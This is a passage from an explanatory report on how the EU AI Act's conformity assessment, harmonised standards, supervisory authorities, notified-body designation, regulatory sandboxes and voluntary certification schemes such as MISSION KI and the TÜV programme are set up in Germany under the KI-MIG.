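Jacobs and colleagues object that under internal control (Annex VI), the provider checks its quality management only once, with nothing like the periodic audits in Annex VII. They consider this a serious weakness for AI, because a system that keeps learning can get worse after sale, and a single inspection of an opaque model may not reveal how it will behave. It also takes time to see whether the provider follows its own procedures.

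The two annexes do differ, even if the German Accreditation Body has a professional interest in outside assessment and its staff might be expected to favour more of it. The maker of the ranking tool faces no scheduled outside audit under this procedure, although the tool could affect thousands of applicants who never chose to use it.

The Act limits the role of professional certifiers at first because, according to recital 125, they had more experience with product safety than with the risks of the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III. The Commission can later extend Annex VII to these systems, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale, and authorities can intervene. These are reasonable arguments for starting cautiously, but they rely heavily on supervision after a system is in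 use.

Jacobs and colleagues note that other scholars criticise the Act for relying on private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. They also found a gap in the Act itself. AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if the product law requires third-party assessment, and medical device law exempts most custom-made devices, including some whose failure could kill a patient. The high-risk rules therefore do not cover AI safety components in those devices. The July amendment kept the third-party assessment condition.

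Jacobs and colleagues warn that a CE marking does not protect a company from product liability claims, and that passing an assessment procedure often does not prove that the product meets every safety requirement. This warning is relevant to companies that hope a voluntary MISSION KI result will reduce their liability, since even the compulsory procedure does not give them immunity.

### Disputes over who writes the standards

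The Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies, whose decisions can affect people's rights as well as product safety. How much error is acceptable in a hiring tool, for example, is partly a political question. In 2025 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry (case 1974/2025/MIK) into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability when it adopts harmonised standards for AI.

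CEN and CENELEC say that JTC 21 has drawn the widest participation in the history of European AI standardisation, including small companies, academics and civil society groups. They have set up a task group on inclusiveness and note that the public enquiry remains open even under the accelerated procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) adds that ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the start. The Commission describes its observers and its review of standards before citation as safeguards for the Act's aims.

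However, wide participation does not show who had influence, and a small group was to finish the six most delayed drafts. The Commission's review can catch a standard that falls short of the law, but it is less suited to correcting an imbalance among the experts. A standard can match the Act and still settle every open question in the way that is cheapest for industry. The decision to leave enquiry comments for a later edition strengthens this concern, particularly for groups that cannot afford to send an expert to years of committee meetings and depend on the enquiry to be heard.

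## Who supervises AI and approves testing bodies in Germany?

The Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways, is Germany's main supervisor for AI. Its powers over AI come from the KI-MIG, the German law that implements the AI Act. Several other authorities keep some responsibilities, and the Bundesnetzagentur does not approve the organisations that test high-risk systems.

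### From draft to law

The AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to choose their authorities, and Germany missed the deadline. The federal cabinet adopted a bill on 11 February 2026, according to *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act* by the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

The bill left AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to the authorities that already supervise those products. On 27 March the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states (Länder), asked for the Bundesnetzagentur to take on these cases too, as recorded in the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026). But according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), the Bundestag kept the product authorities in charge when it passed the law on 11 June, and the Bundesrat let it through on 10 July. The law took effect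 on 29 July, almost a year late and two days after the EU's own amendment of the Act.

The full package, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), also changes three other German laws. One of the changes extends whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act. This could matter most for systems under internal control, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company assessed its own system carelessly.

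### What the Bundesnetzagentur does

The agency's largest task is market surveillance, which means checking products that are already on sale or in use. It can demand documents, inspect companies without notice, buy products under a cover identity and order a product off the market. Most of these powers come from a 2019 EU regulation that covers products in general. The KI-MIG also allows authorities to carry out some checks remotely, for example through a programming interface. An inspector could then send invented applications to the Munich company's recruitment tool and compare how it ranks older and younger candidates.

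The agency is also Germany's single contact point for the Act and its central complaints office. A rejected applicant who suspects that the tool is discriminatory can complain there without finding out which authority is responsible. If another authority is responsible, the agency forwards the complaint and tells the applicant which authority received it.

The KI-MIG requires the agency to provide general information, guides and training, particularly for small companies and start-ups. The law provides for advice on whether a specific system is high-risk only when a public body asks, and a ministry has to cover the cost. The agency must publish the main reasoning behind this advice, which may help companies with similar products. Otherwise, a start-up that is unsure how to classify its system has to decide for itself or pay a lawyer.

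Article 99 of the AI Act directly sets the highest fines, up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices. The KI-MIG adds fines of up to 50,000 euros for certain other breaches. For example, a provider can be fined for withholding documents that an authority has requested, and an employer can be fined for failing to give a rejected applicant the explanation that Article 86 requires. Public bodies pay no fines under either law.

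Much of this system will be little used until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. Until then, the agency mainly enforces the bans and the transparency duties.

### What stays with other authorities

The Bundesnetzagentur is responsible wherever the KI-MIG does not name someone else. The text in the Bundesgesetzblatt contains a long list of exceptions:

| AI system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
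| No special rule applies, such as the recruitment tool sold to private employers | Bundesnetzagentur |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | The authority that already supervises the product |
| AI directly connected with a regulated financial activity, such as a bank's credit scoring | BaFin, the federal financial regulator, in most cases |
| High-risk AI for law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and elections | An independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur |
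| AI that Länder or municipal bodies supply or use | An authority chosen under the law of that Land |
| AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising | In most cases, an authority chosen under the law of the Land |

The same product can therefore have two supervisors. If the Munich company sells its tool to a private employer, the Bundesnetzagentur supervises both the company and the employer. If a city administration uses the tool, a Bavarian authority supervises that use.

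The independent chamber consists of the agency's president and vice-presidents. It takes no instructions and must report to the Bundestag every year. The same people also run the agency, so the chamber's independence depends partly on how well they keep the two roles apart. The chamber also supervises less than the table suggests, because the exception for the Länder takes precedence. For example, it does not supervise the use of AI by the Länder's police forces, which employ most German police officers.

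In another exception, the Bundesnetzagentur may act against federal tax and customs authorities only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two cannot agree within a set period, the ministry becomes responsible for the case and would then be judging an authority in its own department.

Data protection authorities keep all their powers under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but the KI-MIG does not make them general supervisors under the AI Act. The AI supervisors must involve them when a case concerns data protection, and both sides may exchange personal data and trade secrets where strictly necessary.

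The law creates a coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur. The centre provides expertise to the other authorities on complex decisions and works towards common answers to legal questions. But it cannot overrule them, so a medical device authority and BaFin could still interpret the same article differently.

### How an organisation becomes a notified body

Some providers, such as the Cologne company with the emotion recognition software, may need a notified body before they can sell their systems. Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* explains that a testing organisation may take on this work only after an authority has verified and designated it and has informed the European Commission and the other member states. In Germany, the process runs as follows:

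1. **Preparation.** The organisation has to meet the requirements in Article 31 of the Act, set out in the European Union's *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2024). It needs enough staff with expertise in AI, a quality management system, liability insurance and rules on confidentiality. It must be independent of the providers it assesses and of their competitors. It may not help to develop or market high-risk AI, or offer consultancy that conflicts with its independence.
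2. **Assessment of competence.** For biometric systems, the German Accreditation Body (DAkkS) examines the organisation and continues to monitor it. For AI in regulated products, the bodies that already do this under the product's own law remain responsible.
3. **Application.** The organisation applies to a notifying authority and describes the systems and procedures it wants to cover. For biometrics, this authority is currently the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). For regulated products, it is the authority that already handles notification for the product.
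4. **Notification.** If the requirements are met, the notifying authority grants permission and notifies the Commission and the other member states. The permission takes effect only if none of them objects. Under the Act's original text, they have two weeks if the organisation is accredited and two months if it is not.

BSI's role in biometrics may be temporary, because the KI-MIG transfers it to whichever authority Germany names for market surveillance under the Cyber Resilience Act. DAkkS already accepts applications for accreditation under that act and works closely with BSI on them.

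VDE offers to coach companies through the voluntary MISSION KI assessment. Under the independence rule, an organisation that had coached the Cologne company in this way could have difficulty acting as its notified body later.

No source names an organisation that Germany or any other EU country has notified under the AI Act. The Commission's public database, NANDO, would list any that exist, and a provider should check it before planning a launch.

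Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, complained that lawmakers had made little use of almost two years available for setting up national designation procedures. It warned that its members might need a completely new designation under the AI Act, and that the extra year until August 2028 did not make up for the lost time. Its members have a commercial interest in quick approval, but the timing supports their complaint. The duties for biometric systems begin earlier, in December 2027. If neither a notified body nor a full set of standards is available by then, the Cologne company will have no lawful way to launch its product.

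### The sandbox pilot in Hesse

The KI-MIG requires the Bundesnetzagentur to run at least one AI regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can develop and test a system before selling it. The agency had already run a pilot project for this in 2025 with the federal data protection commissioner and Hesse's digital ministry. ZEVEDI's *Begleitforschung zum „Pilotprojekt KI-Reallabor“*, published in March 2026, is the final report on the pilot. The same ministry funds ZEVEDI, a research network of Hessian universities, so the evaluation is not entirely independent.

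The pilot began in May 2025 and lasted seven months. The authorities spent about five of those months working with two medical device companies. They agreed a plan with each company, brought in outside experts and finished with an exit report containing recommendations and a roadmap. The AI Quality & Testing Hub, one of the partners in the original MISSION KI consortium, supported the project.

Neither product reached technical testing, because both were at an early stage and the companies had no test data that was clearly lawful to use. The work focused instead on how the AI Act, medical device law and the GDPR fit together. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from the pilot about legal guidance, but almost nothing about how a sandbox would test a working system.

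ZEVEDI concludes that a sandbox should not become a general advice centre. It recommends choosing cases that raise a legal question of interest to many companies, and checking before admission whether suitable data exist. The companies tended to expect more than the authorities could offer, because staff may point out legal requirements but may not give legal advice in the strict sense. Confidentiality was a major concern for the companies, but it conflicts with the aim of sharing lessons with others, including competitors. The pilot did not resolve this conflict.

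For a small company, the exit report could be the most valuable part of a sandbox. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies are supposed to count it in the company's favour, although it does not prove compliance or remove liability. A MISSION KI report has no comparable legal status, but any company can start a MISSION KI assessment at any time, while sandbox places will be scarce. Small companies get priority for those places and normally pay nothing, and the KI-MIG extends the priority to universities, their spin-offs and research institutes.

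### The TÜV certification programme

Companies that want outside confirmation but are not legally required to get it will soon have another option. In November 2026 the TÜV organisations announced their first joint certification programme for AI, which is due to start regular operation in 2027. It has three modules, AI Core Check, AI Risk Coverage and AI Assurance, according to *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* in the IT magazine "manage it". Customers can choose each module separately, and how much evidence they need depends on how they use the system and how risky that use is.

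The three pilot partners were the software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg police and CoPilot Pflege, a project in the care sector. The TÜV organisations, whose own product was being piloted, call the pilot phase a success.

The main difference from a MISSION KI self-assessment is that an outside organisation makes the judgement, using criteria the TÜV companies developed together. This gives a buyer more reason to trust the result, particularly when the company would have preferred a more favourable one. The outside organisation is still not fully independent, because the company it certifies is its customer. Notified bodies also work for the companies they assess, but at least a public authority supervises them.

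A voluntary TÜV certificate does not replace a conformity assessment. This could matter for the police in Baden-Württemberg, since several police uses of AI are high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act.

The TÜV organisations support their case with a survey in which 73% of respondents considered voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important. 55% trusted independent testing organisations to check AI reliably, and only 6% trusted the manufacturers. The public would therefore probably be reluctant to accept a self-assessment. But the survey comes from the organisations that sell the certification. Respondents could also call certificates important without having to pay for them, so the survey does not show that customers would pay more for a certified product.

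### Disputes over the German design

In its press release *KI-MIG*, the TÜV association welcomed the concentration of supervision at the Bundesnetzagentur and called for a rapid build-up of capable supervisory authorities. Testing companies benefit from a strong supervisor, because manufacturers have more reason to pay for a test if they expect to be checked. The association's point is still reasonable, because the Act relies heavily on supervision after sale for systems such as the recruitment tool.

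DIHK (2026), the umbrella organisation of the German chambers of commerce, wanted the law to require supervisors to use their discretion in favour of innovation as far as possible, but the final law contains no such clause.

Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, an article on a blog linked to a data protection consultancy, argues that data protection authorities usually matter more than the Bundesnetzagentur to companies that use AI. The consultancy earns its money from data protection, but the claim is plausible. The GDPR already applies whenever an AI system processes personal data, whatever the system's risk class. A company that uses a low-risk chatbot to answer customers has few duties under the AI Act but many under the GDPR. The grid start-up's tool works with technical data, so neither authority is likely to deal with the company often.

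The Bundestag also had doubts about the divided structure, and the government must evaluate it within 18 months, by January 2028. The duties for Annex III systems begin less than two months before that deadline, so the first review will have very little high-risk supervision to examine. A second review is due by July 2029.

### No official role for the MISSION KI standard

The KI-MIG does not mention MISSION KI, and no source reports that the Bundesnetzagentur has endorsed the standard or given it a role in supervision. Inspectors do not have to accept a MISSION KI report as evidence, and having one does not exempt a company from checks.

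The law gives the coordination centre two tasks, either of which it could use to promote the standard, for instance by suggesting it to small companies that don't know where to start. The first is to make it easier to draw up codes of conduct under Article 95(2), which covers the EU ethics guidelines that the standard builds on. The second is to provide recommendations on testing, to encourage uniform application of the Act across Germany. A recommendation from the centre would probably increase uptake more than the partners' own advertising, though it would not change the standard's legal position.
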